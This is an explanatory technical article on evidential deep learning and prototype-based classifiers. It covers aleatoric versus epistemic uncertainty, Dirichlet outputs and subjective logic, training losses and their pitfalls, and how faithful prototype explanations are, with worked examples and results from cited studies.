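# Interpretability of Evidential Deep Learning and Prototype-Based Neural Classifiers

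## What uncertainty estimates and explanations are meant to tell a user

Evidential deep learning trains neural-network classifiers to output an amount of support for each class along with the predicted class. A low total can warn the user that the network has little evidence for its prediction. Prototype-based classifiers are neural networks that compare an input with typical examples learned in training and present those examples as the explanation of the decision. A doctor who receives the output "pneumonia, 0.9" may want to know how far to rely on the number and what in the X-ray led to it. Evidential outputs are meant to meet the first need, and prototypes the second. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that medical AI tends to meet one need without the other: explanation methods identify the influential parts of an input but don't indicate how reliable the prediction is, while uncertainty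 scores don't explain where the uncertainty comes from. Some researchers have therefore built networks that use both evidence and prototypes.

### From an input to class probabilities

Most neural classifiers have two stages. A feature extractor, usually a long stack of layers, turns the input into a list of numbers called the feature vector. A decision layer then turns the feature vector into one raw score per class, called a logit. The space of all possible feature vectors is the latent space. Two photographs are close in latent space when their feature vectors are similar, though they may not look alike to a person. Many image networks keep a coarse grid with one feature vector per cell, which makes it possible to compare individual parts of an image.

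Softmax is the standard function for converting logits into probabilities. It divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so class k receives exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The user therefore does not see any information that the overall level of the logits might carry about the total amount of support.

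### Two readings of an even split

Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) point out in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of evidential methods, that a two-class network may assign each class a probability of 0.5 for two different reasons. The input may lie where the classes overlap, in which case a perfect model would also split the probability evenly. Or the input may resemble nothing in the training data, and the even split reflects ignorance.

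The two cases are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data, as when classes overlap. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. The remedies differ. In *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Henning (2026) gives the example of an inspection camera placed at an angle where dust and a real impurity look the same. More labelled pictures from that angle would not help, but a person can turn the part and look again. When the uncertainty is epistemic, collecting and labelling examples of the unfamiliar kind often makes more sense.

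*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) measures the ambiguity in an experiment with three classes, generated as round clouds of points so that the true class probabilities were known everywhere. The experiment moved an input from the midpoint of the clouds into empty space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true aleatoric uncertainty was 0.994 at the midpoint and 0 at the far end, but the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the prediction spreads over the classes, was at its maximum in both places.

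Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that earlier detectors of unknown objects on the road often raise false alarms on classes that are known but rare in the training data, because the detectors cannot distinguish the uncertainty caused by rare classes from the uncertainty caused by unknown objects. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, for instance an object of a class that the training set did not contain. Researchers commonly grade detectors of such inputs by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the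 order of the scores, so a detector can reach a high AUROC even if the sizes of its scores are meaningless.

Softmax can also err in the other direction, by giving high confidence to an input unlike anything in the training set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, under a mild condition on the weights, the gaps between the logits grow with distance, and the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network gives the classes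 nearly equal probabilities far from the training data, because its logits are sums of terms that shrink toward zero with distance from stored training points. This contrast gives some support to classifiers that compare inputs with stored points, but the proof concerns distances between raw inputs, whereas a prototype network measures distance after a learned feature extractor.

It is less clear how much the ReLU result matters for photographs. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to them, because pixel values have an upper limit. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) attributes the failures in two-dimensional illustrations to the simplicity of the setting. Many of the far-away points there are in effect training examples multiplied by a large number, which is not how a photograph of an unfamiliar object differs from the training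 data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), however, cites many researchers who say that softmax outputs do not capture epistemic uncertainty. The two positions are compatible if the second is read narrowly. Softmax confidence may well drop on many unfamiliar inputs, but a drop alone does not show whether unfamiliarity or class overlap caused it.

The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also looser than the names suggest. Henning notes that a coin toss is aleatoric for someone who does not measure the throw, but for someone who does, the remaining uncertainty is about physics and therefore epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers: measuring an additional feature can reduce the aleatoric part. Defining epistemic uncertainty as what more data could reduce also needs a qualification. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not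 the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two regions, where all the training data come from the first and a hidden coin decides the labels in the second. More data from the first region cannot help predict those labels, but a single label from the second reveals them all. So whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Definitions also differ on when epistemic uncertainty is high. In an example from *Position* (2025), only two candidate models remain, and each is certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain possible.

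### The Dirichlet distribution

An evidential classifier is meant to distinguish ambiguity from ignorance by outputting a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single list of them. With three classes, the probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃) sum to one, so each possible list is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and the centre represents a probability of one third for each. A Dirichlet distribution over this triangle has one positive parameter per class, α₁, α₂ and α₃, and its density at a point is proportional to p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × p₃^(α₃−1). The sum of the parameters is the Dirichlet strength S, and the mean probability of class k is α_k / S.

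Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, describe three shapes that such a distribution should take. The parameter values below are examples, and the spread is the standard deviation of p₁.

| Parameters | Where the density lies | Mean probabilities | Spread of p₁ | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 1, 1 | Peaked at a corner | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.04 | Confident in class 1 |
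| 30, 30, 30 | Peaked at the centre | one third each | 0.05 | The classes overlap here |
| 1, 1, 1 | Flat over the triangle | one third each | 0.24 | No support for any class |

The central peak and the flat distribution have the same mean, so a user who saw only the mean could not tell them apart. Malinin and Gales show that an ordinary softmax classifier has the same limitation. If each α_k is the exponential of the corresponding logit, the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies all the parameters, and therefore S, by the same factor, but does not change the mean. Standard training optimizes only the mean, so it leaves S undetermined. Malinin and Gales therefore changed the training objective to favor a sharp distribution on ordinary training data and a flat one on out-of-distribution examples. They also introduced the term distributional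 uncertainty for uncertainty that comes from a mismatch between training and test data, which the Bayesian tradition counts as part of epistemic uncertainty.

The parameters can naturally be read as counts. In Bayesian statistics, someone who starts from the flat distribution (1, 1, 1) and observes ten cases of the first class arrives at (11, 1, 1). In evidential networks, the evidence for a class, a non-negative number that the network outputs, serves as the count. The vacuity, the share of belief left unassigned for lack of evidence, falls as S rises. But the network computes the parameters for a new image from its feature vector with a learned function, not by counting cases, so whether they behave like counts has to be tested empirically.

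In an example from Ulmer and colleagues, an evidential network distinguishes overlap between classes from unfamiliar input quite well. They trained it on petal measurements of three species of iris and compared it with two older ways of estimating uncertainty, an ensemble of 50 networks and a single network with randomly disabled units. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the evidential network placed its density between those two species. For a point far from all the data, its distribution was almost flat, while the other two methods still favoured two of the species. The example uses one small dataset and a handful of test points, and Ulmer and colleagues caution that the usual way of training gives a network no incentive to produce these ideal distributions.

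### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

A post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map that colours each region of an image by its estimated influence on the prediction, comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained network. A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the network computes to make its prediction. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype networks, gives the usual argument for built-in explanations: post-hoc methods only approximate the network, whereas a part-prototype network bases its decision solely on scores for how closely parts of the image match learned prototypes.

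Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other explanation. They cite attention weights, which set how heavily a language model weights each word of its input. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. Prototype networks give a particular reason for caution. Their similarity scores are used in the prediction, but a list of scores would mean little to a user, who is instead shown a patch from a training image and a highlighted region of the new one. Because a prototype is a vector in latent space, some procedure has to choose the pixels that represent it, and that choice plays no part in the prediction.

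### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when its prediction is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. User approval and improved user performance are therefore not tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one to interpret a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

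*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes everyday cases where the faithfulness of an explanation matters. A clinician may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs, and a developer may use one to look for the spurious feature behind an error; an unfaithful explanation misleads both. Lenders in the United States must by law give applicants the actual principal reasons for refusing them credit.

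Nobody can check faithfulness directly, because an explanation is needed only when the network's computation can't itself be read. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies, each with its own assumptions. One minimal test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. If a method still produces the same explanation, it explains nothing about the network, a point that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats from earlier work. Other tests delete or keep parts of the input and check whether the prediction changes, and these can conflict. Suppose that a network can recognise a cardinal by either its red crest or its black face, and that the explanation names only the crest. The prediction survives when everything but the crest is removed, which counts for the explanation on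 the test of sufficiency. But it also survives when only the crest is removed, which counts against the explanation on the test of comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace such conflicts partly to a choice about what the explanation is meant to show about the model, which the word "faithful" doesn't specify. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails.

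### What a prototype explanation claims

Much of the research on prototype networks uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with the positions of body parts marked. A typical explanation for one of these photographs highlights the bird's throat, places a patch from a training image beside it, and presents the two as looking alike. Whether this explanation is faithful involves three separate questions.

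A box around the throat implies that the pixels inside it are responsible for the prototype activation, which is the score for how strongly a prototype matches anywhere in the image. Elhadri and colleagues list misalignment between the displayed region and the activation among the field's open problems. Researchers can test for it by altering pixels inside and outside the box and recomputing the score.

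A prototype match may not mean what a person takes it to mean. Someone who sees two red throats side by side will probably conclude that the network responded to red throats, but the similarity score measures only closeness in latent space. It does not specify whether colour, shape, texture or something in the background brought the vectors together. Checking the viewer's interpretation is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. It fits better with the approach of Shanklin and colleagues. If "this looks like that" is a claim about the model in ordinary visual terms, it can be false even when the similarity score is exactly the number that the network used.

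The prototypes displayed to a user may not fully account for the decision. A part-prototype network typically adds up weighted similarity scores from many prototypes, but a user will look at only a few. Elhadri and colleagues report that such networks often learn too many prototypes, or several that duplicate one another. The few displayed may then contribute only a small part of the total score, even if each has the right region and the right meaning.

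## How evidential deep learning turns network outputs into evidence

Evidential deep learning keeps a classifier's feature extractor and logits and changes only the last step and the training objective. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the name and the standard method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). They wanted a network trained on handwritten digits to output "I do not know" when given a picture of a cat.

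### From logits to evidence

Sensoy and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, so that negative logits become zero and positive ones stay as they are. The result for class k is the evidence e_k, which can be any number from zero upward. With K classes, the other quantities follow by arithmetic:

- Dirichlet parameter: α_k = e_k + 1
- Dirichlet strength: S = α_1 + … + α_K
- belief mass: b_k = e_k / S
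- vacuity: u = K / S
- class probability, the mean of the Dirichlet distribution: p̂_k = α_k / S

The belief masses and the vacuity add up to 1 because the total evidence plus K equals S. Adding 1 to each e_k makes the distribution flat when there is no evidence. Here are four cases with three classes.

| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | S | Belief masses | Vacuity | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
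| 9, 0, 0 | 10, 1, 1 | 12 | 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | one third each |
| 9, 9, 9 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0.3 each | 0.1 | one third each |
| 9, 9, 0 | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 0.43, 0.43, 0 | 0.14 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.05 |

Evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9) gives the same class probabilities, but the vacuity is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The size of a unit of evidence depends on the scale the network learned in training, because the formulas don't fix it.

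### What subjective logic contributes

The formulas for belief and vacuity come from subjective logic, a formal system Audun Jøsang developed for reasoning with uncertain opinions. It builds on Dempster-Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a set of classes as well as to a single class. Someone who can tell only that an animal is a husky or a wolf may put belief on the pair, and someone who knows nothing may put all of it on the full set of classes. Dempster-Shafer theory also has a rule for combining beliefs from several sources, which some prototype classifiers use. The standard evidential network uses only a restricted version of the theory, in which belief goes to single classes or to the full set, and vacuity is the share on the full set.

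An opinion in subjective logic also contains a base rate a_k for each class, which is the probability of the class before any evidence and normally equals 1/K. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the unassigned belief can then be divided among the classes to give each a "projected probability" of b_k + a_k × u. For evidence of (9, 0, 0), the first class has a projected probability of 0.75 + 0.25/3 = 0.83, which is also its mean probability under the Dirichlet distribution. The projected probability always equals this mean, and once the base rates and the weight of the prior are fixed, each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution.

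Subjective logic defines a mapping between beliefs and Dirichlet distributions, but it does not specify how to measure the evidence in an image. The network has to learn this from training data that give the correct class of each image but not the correct amount of evidence.

### Conflicting evidence

Vacuity depends only on the total. It is lower for (9, 9, 0) than for (9, 0, 0), although the second supports a clear decision and the first does not. Subjective logic has a separate measure, dissonance, for belief divided among competing classes. It starts from the balance between two belief masses:

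Bal(b_j, b_k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k)

The balance is 1 when the masses are equal and 0 when only one class has any belief. Dissonance combines these balances:

diss = Σ_k b_k × [Σ_{j≠k} b_j × Bal(b_j, b_k)] / [Σ_{j≠k} b_j]

For each class, the fraction is the average balance with its competitors, weighted by their belief. The formula multiplies that average by the class's own belief and sums over all classes. A class without competitors contributes zero.

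With evidence of (9, 9, 0), the first two classes have equal support, so the dissonance is 0.43 + 0.43, or 0.86. It is 0.9 for (9, 9, 9) and 0 for both (9, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). High vacuity thus indicates missing evidence, and high dissonance indicates conflicting evidence. Gao and colleagues warn against equating dissonance with aleatoric uncertainty. Two parts of an image may point to different classes because the classes overlap or because the model has not learned which part matters, so dissonance can include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

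A network may also have good evidence that the answer is one of two classes without any evidence for either in particular. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty*, trained networks on images, some of which had labels of this kind, such as a blurred animal labelled "husky or wolf". These networks also output evidence for sets of classes, and the belief assigned to those sets is called vagueness. In one of the paper's examples, class 1 has 3 units of evidence and the set of classes 2 and 3 has 24, which gives a vagueness of 0.8 and a dissonance of 0.2. If classes 2 and 3 instead have 12 units each, vagueness drops to 0 and dissonance rises to 0.744. Vacuity is 0.1 in both cases. An ordinary evidential network can't output evidence for a set, so it must express the first case as conflict or as missing evidence.

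### Three candidate losses

A training loss has to compare the predicted Dirichlet distribution with a single correct label. Sensoy and colleagues derived three such losses. In the formulas below, c is the correct class, and y_k is 1 if k = c and 0 otherwise.

The first is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, log S − log α_c. This equals −log(α_c / S), so it is the usual cross-entropy loss applied to the mean of the distribution. The second averages the cross-entropy loss over all the probability lists that the Dirichlet distribution allows, which gives ψ(S) − ψ(α_c). Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm for large numbers. The third averages the squared distance between the label and the probabilities:

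L = Σ_k [(y_k − p̂_k)² + p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1)]

Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared-error loss because, in their experiments, the other two losses produced excessively high belief masses and trained less stably. They did not give a theoretical explanation for this.

The squared-error loss has the advantage of splitting into two interpretable terms, the error of the mean prediction and the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy and colleagues proved that the variance term is always smaller than the error term for each class, so fitting the labels takes priority. They also proved that the error falls when the correct class gains evidence and when the strongest wrong class loses some.

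The variance term, however, shrinks as S grows, no matter which classes the evidence supports. If class 1 is correct, evidence of (0, 0, 0) and of (9, 9, 9) gives the same error, 0.667, but the variance term is 0.167 for the first and 0.022 for the second. The loss is therefore lower when the network assigns equal evidence to every class than when it assigns none, even though equal evidence doesn't help identify the correct class.

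### The penalty on misleading evidence

Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the problem with MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digit images. A network may learn to treat a large circle as evidence for a zero, but a six can contain the same circle. If there are few such sixes in the training data, weakening the link between circles and zeros would raise the total loss, so the network keeps producing some evidence for zero when given a six. This is harmless as long as the network produces more evidence for six. But if the network cannot classify an image correctly, the researchers want its total evidence to shrink to zero.

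The training loss includes a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The calculation first sets the correct class's Dirichlet parameter to 1, leaving the others unchanged, and then takes the KL divergence from this modified distribution to the flat Dirichlet distribution. Evidence for the correct class therefore does not increase the penalty, which is zero only if every wrong class has zero evidence.

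The weight of the penalty rises during training according to λ_t = min(1, t/10), where t is the current epoch (one pass through the training data), so the penalty applies in full from the tenth epoch on. Early in training the network misclassifies many images that it could later learn, and a full penalty might drive their evidence to zero too soon. In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) report results suggesting that the schedule matters. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network reached 88.5 percent accuracy with the gradual schedule but only 75.0 percent with a constant weight of 1.

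The table gives each part of the loss at full penalty when class 1 is correct.

| Evidence | Error | Variance | KL penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0, 0 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 9, 9, 0 | 0.503 | 0.025 | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.667 | 0.022 | 2.20 | 2.89 |

The penalty corrects the preference for (9, 9, 9) over (0, 0, 0), but it also discourages conflicting evidence when an image really is ambiguous. If annotators would assign an image to class 1 half of the time and to class 2 the other half, evidence of (9, 9, 0) would describe it well. But the average loss over the two labels is lowest near (0.25, 0.25, 0), where vacuity is 0.86 and dissonance only 0.14, so the output resembles that for an unfamiliar image. This calculation treats the image in isolation, and a real network may not reach the minimum because it uses the same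 weights for all images. Chen and colleagues object to the penalty on similar grounds, arguing that a badly written 3 should produce some evidence for an 8 because the two digits share visual patterns.

### The original experiments

The 2018 experiments used LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s. In the best-known experiment, Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1 from 0 to 180 degrees. The softmax version assigned high probability to the wrong digits, classifying the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. In the evidential version, the class probabilities dropped sharply and the vacuity rose from about 50 degrees on.

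Changing the output barely reduced accuracy on MNIST, where the evidential network reached 99.3 percent, against 99.4 for the softmax network and a range of 99.1 to 99.5 across all the competing methods. On five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), the evidential network reached 83 percent, the softmax network 76, an ensemble 79, and the two best methods 84. These figures count every prediction with a vacuity of 1 as an error, although such an output is in effect no answer. When Sensoy and colleagues discarded predictions above a vacuity threshold and gradually lowered the threshold, the accuracy of the remaining predictions rose to 100 percent.

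Sensoy and colleagues tested the digit network on out-of-distribution images of letters, and the five-class network on images from the other five CIFAR-10 classes. The evidential predictions were closer to uniform across the classes than those of any competing method. They reported these results as curves, without summary scores. They also measured uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities, because the competing methods have no vacuity. This made the comparison fair, but evidence of (0, 0, 0) and evidence of (9, 9, 9) give the same entropy. The results therefore show that uncertainty was high on unfamiliar images, but not whether the network could separate a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

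The last experiments used adversarial examples, images altered slightly to cause errors. Sensoy and colleagues generated them with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, a network with randomly disabled units kept the highest accuracy under attack but remained confident in its wrong answers. The evidential network was less accurate but assigned high uncertainty to its errors. The comparison left out the ensemble, which had already trained on adversarial examples.

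Sensoy and colleagues described their lead over earlier methods as large, but results in later tests on bigger networks were more modest. Chen and colleagues trained several methods on CIFAR-10 and used six other image collections as unfamiliar inputs. They scored detection of these inputs by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 means perfect separation. The original evidential method averaged 82.3, ahead of randomly disabling units at 79.8 but behind the 84.5 of an ensemble of five networks, which needs five times the computation.

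### Two other ways to obtain a Dirichlet distribution

The Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales use the exponentials of the logits as Dirichlet parameters, without adding 1, so parameters can fall below 1. They are also trained on out-of-distribution examples. The target for a familiar image is concentrated near the correct class, with a little density moved to the other classes. Ulmer and colleagues report that Malinin and Gales later reversed the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, because the original order could lead to a distribution with several peaks. Sensoy and colleagues' method needs no out-of-distribution examples, which are not always available and cannot cover every input a network may receive. But this means the network isn't trained directly on unfamiliar inputs, and the hope is that low evidence on hard training images carries over to unfamiliar ones.

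Posterior Networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, tie evidence to the training data more closely. Ulmer and colleagues give the formula as

α_k = 1 + N_k × p(z | k)

where N_k is the number of training examples of class k, z is the feature vector of the new input, and p(z | k) is the density of class k at that point of the latent space. A normalizing flow, a model that learns probability densities, estimates p(z | k) for each class. If a class has 1,000 training examples and the density at z is 0.009, the class receives 9 units of evidence. Far from the training examples of every class the density approaches zero, and the distribution becomes flat again.

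A Posterior Network therefore assigns evidence to a class when the input lies where that class's training examples lie in the latent space. This still depends on the feature extractor. If it maps an unfamiliar image to a crowded region of that space, the image will receive plenty of evidence. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Chen and colleagues, Posterior Networks averaged 82.5 on unfamiliar images, about the same as the original evidential method.

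### Which parts of the recipe are necessary

Chen and colleagues examined three choices in the original recipe that subjective logic does not require. Their simplified version, Re-EDL, drops all three.

The first choice is the 1 that the recipe adds to each evidence value. With 100 classes, these additions total 100, so a network that assigns 100 units of evidence to one class and none to the others gives that class a probability of only 101/200, about one half. Re-EDL replaces the 1 with λ, so that α_k = e_k + λ, and selects λ on validation data. With λ = 0.1, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.91. The second choice is the variance term, which Chen and colleagues argue always pushes the network toward more evidence. The third is the KL penalty. The table shows how the detection of unfamiliar images changed when they altered each choice separately.

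| Change to the original recipe | Mean AUPR on six collections |
|---|---|
| None | 82.32 |
| Adjustable λ | 83.75 |
| No variance term | 82.36 |
| No KL penalty | 84.50 |
| All three changes | 85.46 |

The scores vary by roughly one to one and a half points between training runs, so removing the variance term alone made no measurable difference. Removing the KL penalty had the largest effect, but it did not always improve results. On test images with added noise, a variant that kept the penalty was generally better than Re-EDL at both classifying images and detecting the noisy ones.

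Chen and colleagues also recorded how much evidence the networks produced. With the penalty, an average CIFAR-10 test image received 283 units for the correct class and 1.7 for all the wrong classes combined. Without it, the average image received 1,123 and 49. Unfamiliar images received 29 units with the penalty and 471 without. With ten classes, these amounts correspond to vacuities of about 0.26 and 0.02. The network without the penalty ranked unfamiliar images better, but a user would read its vacuities for them as near certainty. AUPR, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. A developer can therefore set a threshold on either network to flag unfamiliar images, but a person who reads vacuity as a share of missing belief would be misled, especially by the network without the penalty.

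Chen and colleagues consider the output formula essential. Re-EDL converts logits to evidence with softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive. It then adds λ to each class's evidence and divides by the sum. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5), but softplus with λ = 1 gives vacuities of 0.42 and 0.14. In their tests, replacing softmax with this formula under the same squared-error loss raised the mean AUPR from 81.3 to 85.5. The benefit may thus come more from keeping the overall level of the logits than from the special losses.

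### What the output explains

An evidential output can indicate whether a prediction is uncertain because there is too little evidence or because the evidence conflicts. It is less good at showing which class the epistemic uncertainty concerns. This can matter in medicine, where uncertainty between two harmless conditions is less serious than uncertainty between a harmless condition and a dangerous one.

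Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide epistemic uncertainty among the classes. Their method does not use an evidential network. It runs an input through many plausible versions of a model, 30 in their medical experiment, and records how the probability of each class varies. The share of class k is

C_k = Var[p_k] / (2μ_k)

where μ_k is the mean probability of class k and Var[p_k] its variance across the runs. The formula comes from a second-order approximation of entropy. The shares add up to roughly the mutual information, a standard measure of how much the versions of the model disagree. Division by μ_k keeps rare classes visible. A class with a mean probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance above about 0.01, even if the versions disagree about it as much as possible.

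Toure and Stephens tested the method on 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for damage from diabetes. The model referred its most doubtful cases to a doctor, and the test measured how often it labelled a serious case as safe among those it kept. Ranking cases by the larger C_k of the two serious grades gave a score for such misses, averaged over all possible numbers of referrals, of 0.285, compared with 0.436 for mutual information. When the model kept 80 percent of the cases, it missed 30.2 percent of the serious ones with C_k and 33.9 percent with mutual information. The advantage depended on how Toure and Stephens produced the versions of the model. When they did so by randomly disabling units, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.419 and 0.425.

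An evidential network cannot provide the same information because a Dirichlet distribution has one overall strength, S, and no separate parameter for the model's uncertainty about each class. The variance of p_k is p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/(S + 1), so the formula gives C_k = (1 − p̂_k) / (2(S + 1)). The least probable class therefore always gets the largest share, and the sum of the shares depends only on K and S.

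The output also does not identify the features behind the evidence. If a digit image produces 9 units of evidence for zero and 9 for six, the network found equal support for both. The output would be the same whether the support for zero came from the circle, the thickness of the stroke, or a smudge in the corner. Finding the source requires either a separate explanation method or a network that computes its evidence from something a person can inspect, such as similarity to prototypes.

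## Whether the evidence score measures what the model does not know

An evidential network outputs high vacuity when its evidence values are small. Whether small values mean that the network has learned too little about an input depends on what the training loss rewards.

### Why the standard losses favour unlimited evidence

Suppose 70 percent of inputs of a certain kind belong to class 1 and the rest to class 2. A two-class network that has learned this outputs mean probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which do not determine the Dirichlet strength S. If S measured knowledge, it would be low when the network had learned these probabilities from ten training examples and high when it had learned them from ten thousand.

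With these probabilities, the error term of the squared-error loss averages 0.42 over the labels for any S. The variance term is 0.42/(S + 1), which is about 0.038 at S = 10 and 0.004 at S = 100. A larger S therefore always lowers the loss, and by the same amount whether there are ten examples or ten thousand. The averaged cross-entropy loss behaves the same way. The marginal-likelihood loss depends only on the mean, so it does not determine S.

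| S | Squared error | Averaged cross-entropy | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.458 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| 100 | 0.424 | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| limit as S grows | 0.420 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, derive the same result for their evidential network, which predicts whether a user will click on a search result. They train it to maximize the likelihood of the observed clicks, averaged over the predicted distribution. An average can't exceed the largest of the values averaged, so a distribution concentrated entirely at the best-fitting point always scores at least as well as a wider one.

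Real networks do not reach infinite evidence because training ends after a fixed number of steps and all inputs share the same weights. The KL penalty on misleading evidence also changes the optimum, but it does not make S depend on the amount of data. The next table shows the evidence that minimizes the average squared-error loss with the full penalty, for a two-class input treated in isolation with unlimited training data.

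| Share of labels in class 1 | Best evidence | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | unlimited, 0 | 0 |
| 99 percent | 23.5, 0 | 0.08 |
| 90 percent | 4.4, 0 | 0.31 |
| 70 percent | 0.9, 0 | 0.70 |
| 50 percent | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.89 |

With unlimited data there is nothing left to learn about any of these inputs, so a measure of missing knowledge would be 0 in every row. The vacuity instead rises with class overlap, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

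### Results for losses in general

Two papers by Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman suggest that a better loss would not fix this problem. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) considered learners that output a distribution over class probabilities and minimize a loss on observed labels. It proved that the losses then in use gave such learners no incentive to represent their epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extended the result to losses in general.

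Suitable losses do exist for ordinary probability forecasts. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 percent chance minimizes expected cross-entropy by reporting 70 percent. Two forecasters might instead report distributions over the chance of rain. One is sure that the chance is exactly 0.7, while the other thinks it could be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, with an average of 0.7. Both expect rain on 70 percent of such days, so they expect the same average loss for any given report. The same reports are therefore best for both, and no loss can make the honest report the single best choice for each, since a single label carries information about the mean of the distribution but not its width.

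The proof applies to losses that compare a prediction with one label at a time. It does not rule out methods that get the width in other ways, such as training several models or measuring how densely the training data cover a region.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to regression and count prediction. It distinguishes two families of losses. A loss applied to the mean prediction is minimized by many distributions of different widths, as with the marginal likelihood above. A loss averaged over the distribution is minimized by a distribution that puts all its probability on one point. A penalty that favours wide distributions prevents this collapse, but the weight of the penalty then partly determines the width.

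To test whether the resulting width is right, Jürgens and colleagues compared it with a reference distribution. This is the distribution of probabilities that ordinary classifiers would give for a particular input if each were trained on a different training set of the same size from the same source. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and it shrinks as training sets grow. They used simulated data, which let them draw as many training sets as they liked, and found that the distributions from evidential training did not match the reference in general. They concluded that evidential uncertainty is relative, so it may rank inputs, but its absolute size has no clear meaning.

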